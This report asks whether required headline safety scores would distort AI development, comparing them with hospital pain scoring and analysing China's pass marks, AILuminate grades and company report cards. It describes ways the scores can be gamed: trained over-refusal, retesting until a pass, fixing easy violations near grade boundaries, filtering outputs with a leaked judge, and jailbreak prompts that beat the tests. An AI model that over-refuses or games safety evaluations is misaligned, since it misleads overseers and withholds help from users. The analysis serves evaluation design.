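# Required safety scores for AI models: would a single number distort developers' behavior, as pain scoring is said to have done in medicine?

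## What a headline safety score is, and why pain scoring is the comparison

A headline safety score is one number or grade that sums up how safe a deployed AI model is, much as a star rating sums up how well a car protects its passengers in a crash. A model here is the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot or coding assistant, and a company deploys it by letting people use it. A government could require the developer or an outside tester to put each model through a set of trials, reduce the results to a single figure and publish it. A score counts as required when a law, regulator, accreditor or payer obliges someone to produce or publish it.

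If every deployed model had to carry a headline safety score, developers might make their models safer, because safer models score better. But they might instead work on raising the score, whether or not that made the models safer. People who worry about this cite American hospitals, where a campaign to score patients' pain is said to have led doctors to prescribe far too many opioids.

The worry about distortion arises because testers can't measure a model's safety directly and must use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Suppose the proxy is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. A developer can raise that share by training the model to tell a would-be poisoner from a toxicologist, which is hard. It is easier to train the model to refuse anything that mentions poison, which also raises the score but deprives the toxicologist of a useful tool. In this report,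 perverse optimization means raising a score without advancing the real goal, or while setting it back. The temptation to do this depends on the stakes, meaning what the scored party gains or loses by the score, such as sales or permission to sell at all.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The suspicion that people spoil a measure by steering with it is much older than AI safety testing, and it goes by two names.

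Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for some measure of the money supply, as a step towards controlling inflation. Each country picked the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many such relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the central banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when pressure is put on it in order to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018) he recalls this as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on a few observations and no deeper analysis. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written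 by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pushing harder on a metric stops helping or starts to do damage.

Retellings of Goodhart tend to omit his point that the authority that sets a target also wants to see it met. When it notices people manipulating the result, it may choose not to intervene so that it can claim success. A regulator that could present a safety score as evidence of its own success would have the same incentive.

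The psychologist Donald T. Campbell made a stronger claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors to teach struggling schoolchildren, based on how much each child's test results improved. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

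Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe different problems, though people use them interchangeably. If only Goodhart's law applies to a required safety score, scores rise while the models stay the same, and buyers and officials gradually come to trust a number that no longer means much. If Campbell's law also applies, developers build worse models than they would have built with no score. People who tell the pain-scoring story are describing Campbell's law, because they say that scoring pain harmed patients, which is much worse than the scores becoming useless.

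### Measuring, publishing and attaching stakes

"Requiring a score" can mean at least three things, and the debate conflates them. A rule can require someone to measure something, require them to publish the result, or tie money or permission to the result, so that a hospital with a poor score earns less or a model with a poor score stays off the market.

Measuring a score, publishing it and tying payment to it are separate steps. A hospital can measure pain without showing the figures to anyone outside, and a government can publish figures while still paying every hospital the same. An in-between arrangement, which is easy to misread, penalizes hospitals only for failing to measure or report. Under such a rule, a hospital loses money if it submits no number but not if it submits a bad one, so the rule by itself gives it no reason to make the number look better.

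The argument that scores distort behavior is mostly about the stakes attached to them. Publishing a score can create stakes through reputation, so publishing is not entirely distinct from tying payment to the score. But evidence that tying payment to a score did harm does not by itself show that measuring did. In the pain episode, different bodies introduced measurement, publication and payment at different dates.

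### The pain episode, 1995 to 2016

Pain scoring began with a complaint that doctors were neglecting pain. David Baker, later an executive at the body that accredits most American hospitals, told the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2016) about a patient he saw as a young internist in the early 1990s. The patient had cancer that had spread and was in severe pain, but was getting no pain medicine because no one had asked. Doctors' reasons for holding back included fear of causing addiction and fear of the authorities who policed controlled drugs.

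On November 12, 1995, in Los Angeles, James Campbell gave the presidential address to the American Pain Society, a professional association of pain specialists. He was a neurosurgeon at Johns Hopkins and is not the Campbell of Campbell's law. Nurses and doctors routinely recorded four vital signs, which were pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. *APS 1995 Presidential Address* (Campbell, 1995) proposed pain as the fifth, with the patient rating it from 0 to 10. Campbell compared a patient who reports a 9 to one with a fever, and said doctors know how to bring a 9 down to a 3. He also argued that doctors were underusing opioids for lasting pain in patients who did not have cancer. He later conceded to NPR (2019) that pain is not, strictly speaking, a vital sign, because it does not reflect a bodily function that keeps a person alive.

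The American Pain Society had no power over any hospital, but its program, as Campbell's speech described it, already included all three kinds of requirement. Campbell wanted staff to measure pain. He wanted pain treatment included in consumer "report cards" on managed-care companies, the insurers that decide which treatments to cover. He also intended to suggest that the society's pain guidelines become part of hospital accreditation.

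The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) acted on the first of these ideas. It runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, and Bangor Daily News (2014) described it as the country's largest government-run health care system. *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis* (Bennett, Guarino and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of veterans who use it at roughly 6.1 million. Because the VHA runs its own facilities, it can instruct them directly. It adopted a national pain strategy in November 1998 and issued a memorandum on pain as the fifth vital sign in March 1999. Under its *Pain as the 5th Vital Sign Toolkit* (2000), inpatients rate their pain on admission and at intervals afterward, outpatients rate it at essentially every visit, and staff record the number beside the other vital signs. A rating of 4 or more should lead to a fuller assessment and prompt treatment.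 The VHA also cautioned staff that the rating is subjective and had them explain to patients that zero pain is not always possible.

The Joint Commission, where Baker worked, is a private non-profit that inspects health care organizations and programs. By the AHA's figures, it accredits and certifies nearly 21,000 of them. It doesn't own or pay hospitals, and Managed Care's *Opioid Critics Take Aim at Pain Standards and Hospital Patient Surveys* attributes its influence to the rule that only accredited hospitals can collect payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the big government insurance programs. This slightly overstates the rule, because a hospital can qualify through a state inspection instead, but few managers would lightly risk losing accreditation.

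The Joint Commission released its pain standards in August 1999 and began scoring hospitals' compliance in 2001. According to *It's all in the timing*, an article for hospital ethics committees, the standards required hospitals to assess the existence, nature and intensity of pain in all patients, record the result in a way that allowed follow-up, train staff, educate patients and families, and collect data on how well pain management was working. The list includes no pain level that hospitals had to reach. Accreditation depended on whether a hospital asked about pain and responded to it, so this was the in-between arrangement, in which the stakes are attached to measuring but not directly to the number. In 2009 the Joint Commission dropped the requirement to assess every patient, except in behavioral health care.

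The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, had the bluntest instrument, because it pays the bills for older Americans' hospital care. With another federal agency it developed HCAHPS (pronounced "H-caps"), the first standard national survey of patients' experience in hospital. Discharged patients fill it in between two days and six weeks after they leave. The dates in CMS's *HCAHPS* separate the different kinds of requirement unusually well:

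- In October 2006 CMS put the survey into use.
- From July 2007 most general hospitals had to collect and submit the data to get their full yearly increase in Medicare rates. CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2012) gives the possible penalty for not reporting as 2 percentage points of that increase.
- In March 2008 CMS published results for the first time, covering 2,521 hospitals and 1.1 million completed surveys.
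- In October 2012 the results themselves began to move money, through Value-Based Purchasing, the Medicare program that adjusts hospital payments by quality scores. Pain management was one of eight survey dimensions that counted.

Hospitals therefore measured patients' views of their pain care for six years, and the results were public for more than four, before Medicare paid any hospital more for a better result.

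Three of the survey questions concerned pain: whether patients had needed medicine for it during their stay, how often it was "well controlled", and how often the staff did "everything they could" to help with it. In a letter to CMS of April 28, 2016, AHA objected that the question about needing medicine could suggest to patients that medicine is the best or only remedy, and it found the phrase "everything they could" particularly troubling. AHA asked CMS to take the questions out of the payment program. It still supported measuring patients' answers and publishing them, and it wanted redesigned questions to return to the payment formula eventually. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, by contrast, had told CMS that the public reporting of patients' satisfaction with their pain care might itself be contributing to opioid use.

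CMS took the same position as AHA. In July 2016 it proposed removing the pain questions from the payment formula while continuing, as AHA reported at the time, to collect and publish the answers. CMS (2016) finalized the change on November 1, 2016, effective from the 2018 fiscal year. It later replaced the pain questions with questions about communication, then removed the new questions from the survey too, starting with patients discharged in October 2019.

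### The accusation and the denial

Opioids are a family of drugs that includes morphine, oxycodone and heroin. They relieve severe pain very well, but they also slow breathing, which is how an overdose kills. The body adapts to them, so a patient who stops after taking them for a long time may feel ill. Some patients develop opioid use disorder, which Bennett and colleagues describe as compulsive use despite the damage it does to a person's life. A doctor who prescribes opioids to someone who could have managed without them exposes that person to these risks for little benefit. When the prescriptions stop, some patients turn to street pills or heroin. Deaths linked to the misuse of prescription opioids reached nearly 19,000 in 2014, then the highest figure on record.

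In April 2016, the campaign group Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing (2016), joined by several dozen doctors, health officials and advocates, wrote to the Joint Commission that requiring hospitals to assess pain routinely in all patients "can lead to overtreatment and overuse of opioid analgesics". Public Citizen's *State Health Officials and Medical Experts Want Rollback of Pain Assessment Requirements* (2016) summarizes the argument of a petition sent to CMS the same day, that linking hospitals' payments to patients' satisfaction with their pain treatment results in overprescribing.

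Baker replied in *The Joint Commission Pain Standards* that the standards do not require drugs, let alone opioids, and that opioid prescriptions had been rising for ten years when the standards took effect. CMS removed pain from the payment formula but maintained that there was "no empirical evidence" that the survey questions influenced prescribing.

### One number per patient, one number per product

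A bedside pain rating describes one patient at one moment. The VHA told staff to get "a single, global estimate" from patients who hurt in several places, so the rating was a headline number, one figure standing for a complicated state. But a hospital collects many ratings, from patients who differ in what they mean by a 6, and each is there to guide the care of the patient who gave it. A doctor can also disregard the rating. Mandell (2016), in *The fifth vital sign*, suspected that most of his colleagues worked as he did in the clinic, "without much interest" in the rating on the intake form, since they would question the patient properly anyway.

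A headline safety score would be a single figure describing a product, an AI model that may have millions of users. The model's developer would also control how it behaves when someone tests it. If the developer retrains the model to improve the score, the change reaches all its users.

The pain measure in HCAHPS more closely resembles a headline safety score. CMS calculated the percentage of each hospital's surveyed patients who gave the most positive answers, published the result, and tied payment to it. Each hospital therefore had one number per dimension, which could be compared with its competitors' numbers. However, the answers came from patients who had felt the pain themselves, so a hospital could influence the answers but could not give them itself.

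## Safety scores already used for AI models and companies

Several organizations already score or grade the safety of AI. China's government uses pass marks when it registers AI services for the public. MLCommons, an industry body, gives chatbots one of five grades. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, grades companies from A+ to F, and another non-profit, SaferAI, rates companies' written safety policies as percentages. Only the Chinese marks are part of a legal procedure. A company that does badly on the others loses some reputation and perhaps some customers.

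### China's pass marks

The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on November 1, 2025, and applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Its main requirement is that at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs be free of 31 listed risks. The list appears in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Eight of the risks concern politics and public order, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, promotion of terrorism, and obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover business misconduct, violations of people's rights (such as their privacy), and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine. Biological weapons and cyberattacks don't appear by name, so passing the test is weak evidence of a model's safety in either area.

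The testers, who may work for the provider, a regulator or an outside evaluator, start from a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank has to be updated every month and include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and judge the answers by hand. They then draw at least 1,000 again and judge the answers with software, using either a keyword search or a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. The model has to reach 90% both times.

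Because the 90% requirement applies to the average over the whole bank, a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. Suppose 50 of a bank's 2,000 questions invite the model to promote terrorism. A model that does so all 50 times but answers every other question acceptably scores 97.5%.

A model could also reach 90% by refusing to answer any sensitive question. To prevent this, the standard requires two more question banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer despite their sensitive subjects, which include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

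The 5% ceiling limits over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It is a paired measure, meaning that it gets worse when someone raises the first measure in the wrong way. A developer who trains a model to refuse anything political will do well on the 95% mark but exceed the ceiling. However, the ceiling covers only subjects in the question bank. A model that refused every toxicologist's requests would still pass if the bank had no questions about poisons, and the standard's minimum list of subjects doesn't include poisons.

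The data that developers train the model on must also meet thresholds. Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and 96% have to be clean, while software checks at least a tenth of the data and has to find 98% clean. A service complies only if it meets every threshold, so a high score on one can't make up for narrowly missing another. China therefore has a list of numerical thresholds rather than a single safety score, and a service that scores 99% where 95% is required gains nothing over one that scores 95%.

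The standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, is formally optional. The "T" marks it as recommended, and a commercial catalogue lists it that way. But providers must register any generative AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, a process Chinese law calls filing, and 796 services had completed it by February 28, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). Live products must display the model's name and filing number but need not display their test results. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that providers file with the provincial office of the internet regulator.

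The standard is partly meant to support filing, according to its introduction. Its 2024 forerunner, which ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English, said providers should run its safety assessment when they file and submit the report. A provider could in principle argue that its service is safe on other grounds, but would have to persuade the office that decides on its filing. The marks therefore probably bind most services that have to file, though less firmly than a statute would. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

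### How much luck there is in a pass

A model's score on a 300-question test is only an estimate of how it would do on all the questions that could have been asked. If the score is near a pass mark, the error in that estimate can determine whether the model passes.

Take the rule that a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first refusal bank. With 300 questions it can miss at most 15. Now take a model whose true refusal rate is 93%, which is below the mark. On average it will miss 21 of 300, but in some draws it will be lucky. If each question is an independent draw from a very large pool, the chance of 15 or fewer misses is the sum, for k from 0 to 15, of

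C(300, k) × 0.07^k × 0.93^(300 − k),

where C(300, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model misses. The sum is 0.103. A model that ought to fail passes about one time in ten.

If a developer has a 10.3% chance of passing on each attempt and can try again with fresh questions, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 42%. It can do this without changing the model or cheating on any attempt, by stopping at the first pass. The standard's method for this test sets a minimum sample but doesn't mention repeat attempts, so whether a provider may do this depends on the officials who read the report.

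The chance of passing by luck depends on the size of the question bank. If the bank has only the minimum 500 questions, and the model always responds to a given question in the same way, a 300-question test covers more than half the bank, so luck affects the score less. The same model then passes a single test about 2.6% of the time. Drawing a larger sample from a large bank lowers the chance much more, to below one in ten thousand with 3,000 questions.

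A model whose true rate is exactly 95% can also fail the 300-question test by chance, and does so 43% of the time. A developer who wants to pass 19 times in 20 needs a true rate of nearly 97%. A noisy test therefore gives developers a reason to aim above the required score or, if they are less cautious, to keep retaking the test. A regulator who counted only the passes could not tell which of these a developer had done.

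### AILuminate's five grades

The non-profit MLCommons grew out of a group that measured how fast computers run AI software. It developed AILuminate, a standard safety test for chatbots, with another non-profit, the AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version. The paper's many contributors include employees of Google and Meta, whose models AILuminate grades.

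The test uses prompts designed to elicit a bad response from the chatbot in one of 12 hazard categories. These range from violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction to defamation, breaches of privacy, and medical or legal advice given without a disclaimer. The chatbot responds to each prompt once, with no follow-up. MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts per language. It publishes 12,000 for practice and hides 12,000 for the official test, so a developer can't train a model on the exact test questions, as the contractors in Texarkana taught them to their pupils.

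A jury of several AI models, some specially trained for the job, classifies each response as violating the safety standard or not, and people check a small percentage. MLCommons keeps the jury's makeup secret because a developer who had a copy could use it to filter a chatbot's responses, blocking every one the jury would classify as a violation. The chatbot would then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

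The violation rate is the share of prompts to which the model gives a violating response. MLCommons grades a model by dividing this rate by the violation rate of a reference system. To set the reference rate, it takes the two best-scoring small models (under 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) that are fairly open for anyone to download, and uses the higher of their violation rates. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The table below gives the grade ranges for reference rates of 4% (an invented figure) and 2%.

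| Grade | Violation rate compared with the reference | Range if the reference is 4% | Range if the reference is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed at 0.1% or less | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | Half or less | Above 0.1%, up to 2% | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times | Between 2% and 6% | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | One and a half times or more, but under three times | From 6% to just under 12% | From 3% to just under 6% |
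| Poor | Three times or more | 12% and above | 6% and above |

Suppose the reference is 4% and a developer's chatbot violates the standard on 6.2% of the 12,000 hidden prompts, or 744 responses. Its grade is Fair. Fixing 25 of those responses would lower the total to 719, just under 6%, and raise the grade to Good. A competitor at 5.9%, with 708 violations, already has a Good. To reach Very Good, it must fix 468 of them to get down to 240. Fixing half that many would make its chatbot much safer without changing its grade.

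The developer just short of a boundary therefore has the most to gain from a small change, and which 25 responses it fixes hardly affects the grade. It could fix the easiest ones, perhaps by adding disclaimers to financial advice, and leave the responses about weapons alone. A developer at 3% could let its violation rate rise to 5.9% to make its chatbot more obliging and still keep its Good grade. A published percentage, unlike the five grades, would count every violation equally, whatever the developer's current rate.

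The reference can also change. If better small models come out and the reference falls from 4% to 2%, a chatbot that stays at 5% drops from Good to Fair without getting any worse. This keeps pressure on developers to improve along with everyone else, as MLCommons intends. But a buyer who sees Good on two products graded in different years can't assume they are equally safe.

By this formula, a chatbot that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero and earn an Excellent. AILuminate's grade has no limit on over-refusal like China's. Developers have to sell their chatbots, and customers would reject one that refused everything. But they might tolerate a somewhat overcautious chatbot, and the grade would reward that caution.

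MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results for 15 systems, most of them models from 2024 that developers have since replaced. None got Excellent, four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Two models from the French company Mistral appear twice, graded Fair on their own and Good when a filter screens their output. The filter improves safety because users see fewer bad responses, but the Good grade applies only to the model and filter together. Anyone who downloads the model without the filter and builds a product on it is using the version graded Fair.

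The grades are also less exact than they look in the table. A fresh set of 12,000 prompts would typically shift a rate near 6% by about 0.2 percentage points through chance alone, which is the distance between 6.2% and the boundary. Ghosh and colleagues consider errors by the jury a bigger problem. They tuned it to let few bad responses through, so it wrongly flags many acceptable ones. The same bias affects the reference system's rate, so much of it cancels when MLCommons takes the ratio, but the margin of error can still cover more than one grade.

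The prompts are written as if by someone with bad intentions, or someone vulnerable, who has at most moderate technical knowledge. A skilled attacker would succeed far more often. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software to rewrite prompts step by step until they worked against a particular model, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, found that several leading models earned Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

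No law requires an AILuminate grade. MLCommons designed the single grade for people without technical training who have to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release or buy a system. *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026), a February announcement from MLCommons, describes plans to turn the results into a risk label for company boards and purchasing departments, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program would also offer developers practice tests to use while they adjust a model and an official test when they are ready. If big customers start to insist on the label, a developer could lose contracts over its grade, and it would have ample opportunity to practice for the test. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* warns against relying on the benchmark alone, which is sound advice but conflicts somewhat with the purpose of a label meant to simplify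 decisions.

### Report cards for companies

The Future of Life Institute scores companies, on the theory that a company's habits affect the safety of everything it builds. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Some indicators concern the models, such as results on other organizations' safety benchmarks, but most concern company conduct, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release or protects employees who report problems.

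Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

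Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Its domain grades were:

- B+ for information sharing
- B for governance and accountability
- B- for current harms
- B- for safety frameworks, the written policies on catastrophic risk
- C+ for risk assessment
- D+ for existential safety, which means preparation for extreme risks from future systems

Anthropic's overall C+ matches only one of its six grades. Averaging lets the company's openness make up for its weak plans for extreme risks. The Chinese standard prevents this by requiring a service to pass every test. Whether averaging is reasonable depends on the reader. A company choosing a chatbot supplier may care little about existential safety, but someone who worries mainly about losing control of future AI would learn far more from the D+ for existential safety than from the overall C+. No other company scored higher than D+ in that area.

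Small differences in the average can change the letter grade. Anthropic fell 0.04 short of a B-, which starts at 2.7. OpenAI received 2.31, a C+, in the winter edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and 2.28, a C, in the summer 2026 edition. If five experts had graded each of the six domains, lowering three of the 30 grades by one step, such as from B to B-, would reduce the average by 0.03. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed or whether a drop of 0.03 is meaningful. It also added two indicators and one expert between the editions.

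An average can also stay nearly the same while its components change, so people who follow only the overall score can miss those changes. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and 2.66 a year later. Over that year, its grades rose from C to B- for safety frameworks and from D to D+ for existential safety, while its grades for governance and information sharing fell from A- to B and B+, respectively.

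The Future of Life Institute's index relies mostly on what companies publish, and the institute admits that it can't always tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't disclose its practices. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. One is whether the company completed the institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did. Another is whether it endorsed a public call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that call and still build its products carefully, so the index partly measures agreement with a political position.

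The AI Safety Index has no legal consequences. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told its readers, who include corporate technology buyers, that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The institute relies on embarrassment to influence companies, and it gave three of them an F.

### Percentages for written policies

SaferAI assesses something narrower, the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will identify and control catastrophic risks from their models. Twelve companies published these frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In December 2025, SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for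 Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Each criterion gets one of seven values between 0% and 100%. A framework that barely mentions the topic gets 10%, one that covers it moderately well gets 50%, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers combine the values by weight. In the version of the criteria in Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), coverage of the risks known from the literature makes up half of a subsection, which makes up 40% of the part on identifying risks, which in turn makes up a quarter of the total. That criterion therefore carries 5% of the overall score, so a company that raises its score on it from 50% to 75% gains 1.25 points overall.

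The choice of weights affects SaferAI's percentages more than their apparent precision suggests. SaferAI publishes its weights, the passages it relied on and its reasons for all 780 individual scores, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the results. Readers can't do this with the Future of Life Institute's ratings, because each expert applies their own weights.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company is 18% safe or does 18% of what it should. The scores also cover only what the companies' documents promise. A company that sets a danger threshold far too high to be useful can still get credit for having one, and a company that breaks its promises keeps its score. The researchers give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing its test results and then released its Grok 4 model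 without the usual report. They calculate that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best provision any competitor has for each criterion. Because the scores are based on documents, a company could make those changes with a few weeks of drafting.

California's SB 53 somewhat discourages empty promises by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. A firm commitment that improves a company's rating can therefore also expose it to a fine if it breaks that commitment. This could lead companies to keep their commitments, but it could just as easily lead them to return to vague wording such as "may consider" and accept a lower score.

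Different raters also rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, an independent ratings site, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. The SaferAI researchers explain that they score explicit commitments, whereas the others also count work such as published safety research. That explanation seems right, and it means that a government's choice of method for its headline safety score would determine which company comes out ahead. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company it ranked third. It discloses this, but a regulator would need a stricter rule about who may grade whom.

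## The case that a required score would distort AI development

Critics of a required safety score can argue that it would distort development even if no one cheats. A developer has limited safety researchers and computing power, and any test covers some hazards and misses others. Once the company needs a good score to sell its model, it has more reason to work on the hazards that are tested. Even an honest company will therefore move researchers away from untested hazards, and the score won't measure the effect on those hazards.

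In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco make a similar argument, objecting particularly to combining several tests into one number. "Unified scoring creates distortion", they write, because a model can improve on one aspect of safety while getting worse on another, and the combined score hides this. They also think AI is more vulnerable to the problem than schools or businesses are, because people often ignore even obvious ways to improve their results, whereas a developer can feed test results straight into training and the model adjusts without anyone having to study the test.

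Other critics doubt that the tests could support a regulator's decision. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, reject the assumption that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, can validate an AI system as a crash test validates a car. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that benchmarks become outdated as models all come to score near the top or the questions leak into training data. A regulator who relies on an outdated benchmark may approve a model whose risks are quite different from those the result implies.

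### Two tasks, only one of them measured

The critics' case is based on economic theory about a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. In the standard models of the 1980s, the agent had one task, so paying for results produced more of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Both could be right, because pay influences how hard people work and what they work on. If the burden on a worker depends only on total effort, a reward for one task means the worker gives up more by spending time on the others.

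Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that it can be best to offer no reward for performance. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail, and the contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work for a flat fee. A bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed, so the homeowner does better to pay only the flat fee, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure. By the same reasoning, a government that can't measure the most important parts of safety should not reward developers for the parts it can measure.

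A small example shows the size of the effect. Let m be a developer's effort on measured hazards and u its effort on unmeasured ones, with 100 units of effort in all. Let safety be

√m + √u.

The square roots represent diminishing returns, because the first week of work on a hazard achieves more than the fiftieth. If there is no score and the developer cares equally about both parts, it sets m = u = 50. Safety is then 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1, the highest total that 100 units can produce.

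Now a required score triples the value of the measured part to the developer, which therefore maximizes 3√m + √u. At the best split, the last unit of effort has to earn the same in both places:

3/(2√m) = 1/(2√u), so √m = 3√u, and m = 9u.

The developer puts 90 units into measured hazards and 10 into unmeasured ones. Measured safety rises by 34%, from 7.07 to 9.49, but unmeasured safety falls by 55%, to 3.16, and total safety falls by 11%, to 12.6. A regulator who looked only at the score would see a 34% improvement and conclude that the policy was working.

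### How much new effort a mandate brings

Total effort doesn't have to stay at 100, however. A company that could lose its market over a bad score will probably hire more safety researchers. If it keeps the same nine-to-one split, safety returns to 14.1 when total effort reaches 125, and rises further if effort keeps growing.

Whether effort would rise that far depends on how quickly extra safety work becomes more expensive. With total effort E, the developer can get at most √(10E) from 3√m + √u, compared with √(2E) before the score. If its costs grow with the square of E, it raises total effort to 100 × ∛5, or about 171 units. If every extra unit costs the same as the last, it raises total effort to 500 units and does not reduce its work on unmeasured hazards.

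| Situation | Effort on measured hazards | Effort on unmeasured hazards | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score, total 100 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| Score, total still 100 | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| Score, total 125 | 112.5 | 12.5 | 14.1 |
| Score, costs rise with the square of effort, total 171 | 154 | 17 | 16.5 |
| Score, constant cost per unit, total 500 | 450 | 50 | 28.3 |

The damage in this example comes from a shortage of staff. A company with a deadline next month will take people off other work, but over several years it can recruit and train more. If that is right, a mandate would do most of its harm soon after it took effect, and a long lead time would reduce that harm.

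*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) partly supports the reply. It models a provider that sells other firms access to an AI model, and finds that audits and fines raise the provider's spending on safety. But it assumes perfect enforcement and an audit that measures the right thing, and critics of a headline safety score deny that such an audit exists.

The example also assumes that the developer was dividing its effort correctly before the government intervened. Suppose it began with 10 units on the measured hazards and 90 on the rest, perhaps because the measured ones hurt strangers rather than its customers. Tripling the value of the measured part then leads the developer to split its effort evenly, which raises safety by 12% with no added effort. A score can therefore help even a company with a fixed budget, provided the test covers what the company was neglecting. Critics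 can answer that developers are likely to be handling the most easily tested hazards already. That is plausible, but it depends on the particular test and doesn't follow from the model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also has an exception. The case for rewarding a measured task gets stronger when work on one task makes another easier, as may often happen in safety work. A team that teaches a model to tell a poisoner from a toxicologist has probably learned something it can use on hazards that nobody tests for.

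But adding the two parts together may understate the harm from a required score. At 125 units of total effort, calculated safety has recovered even though effort on unmeasured hazards is still only a quarter of what it was. If one of those hazards is a catastrophe, extra politeness or better privacy doesn't make up for it. If safety is instead modeled as √(m × u), which is zero if either part gets no effort, the shift from 50–50 to 90–10 cuts safety by 40%, and total effort has to reach 167 before safety recovers.

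Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model directly to an AI lab that wants a good benchmark score. Their lab can choose to do more work in total, at a cost, and they conclude that the designer should choose better weights for the test items. For a single item the best weight is

w × x / (x + r × s),

where w is the item's value to society, x is how cheaply the lab can improve on it, s is how noisy the measurement is and r is how much the lab dislikes risk. A precise measure of something improvable deserves nearly its full social value. If r × s is as large as x, it deserves half.

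They also estimated the cheapest way to improve a small model on each of thousands of benchmark questions. For half the questions it was supervised fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on example answers. For only 14% it was pretraining, the long and expensive first stage. A plain average would therefore steer labs toward whatever fine-tuning can fix. These questions tested knowledge and reasoning, but a safety score that counted every hazard equally could similarly favor hazards with quick fixes. Weighting the hazards differently can correct the balance only among those the test includes.

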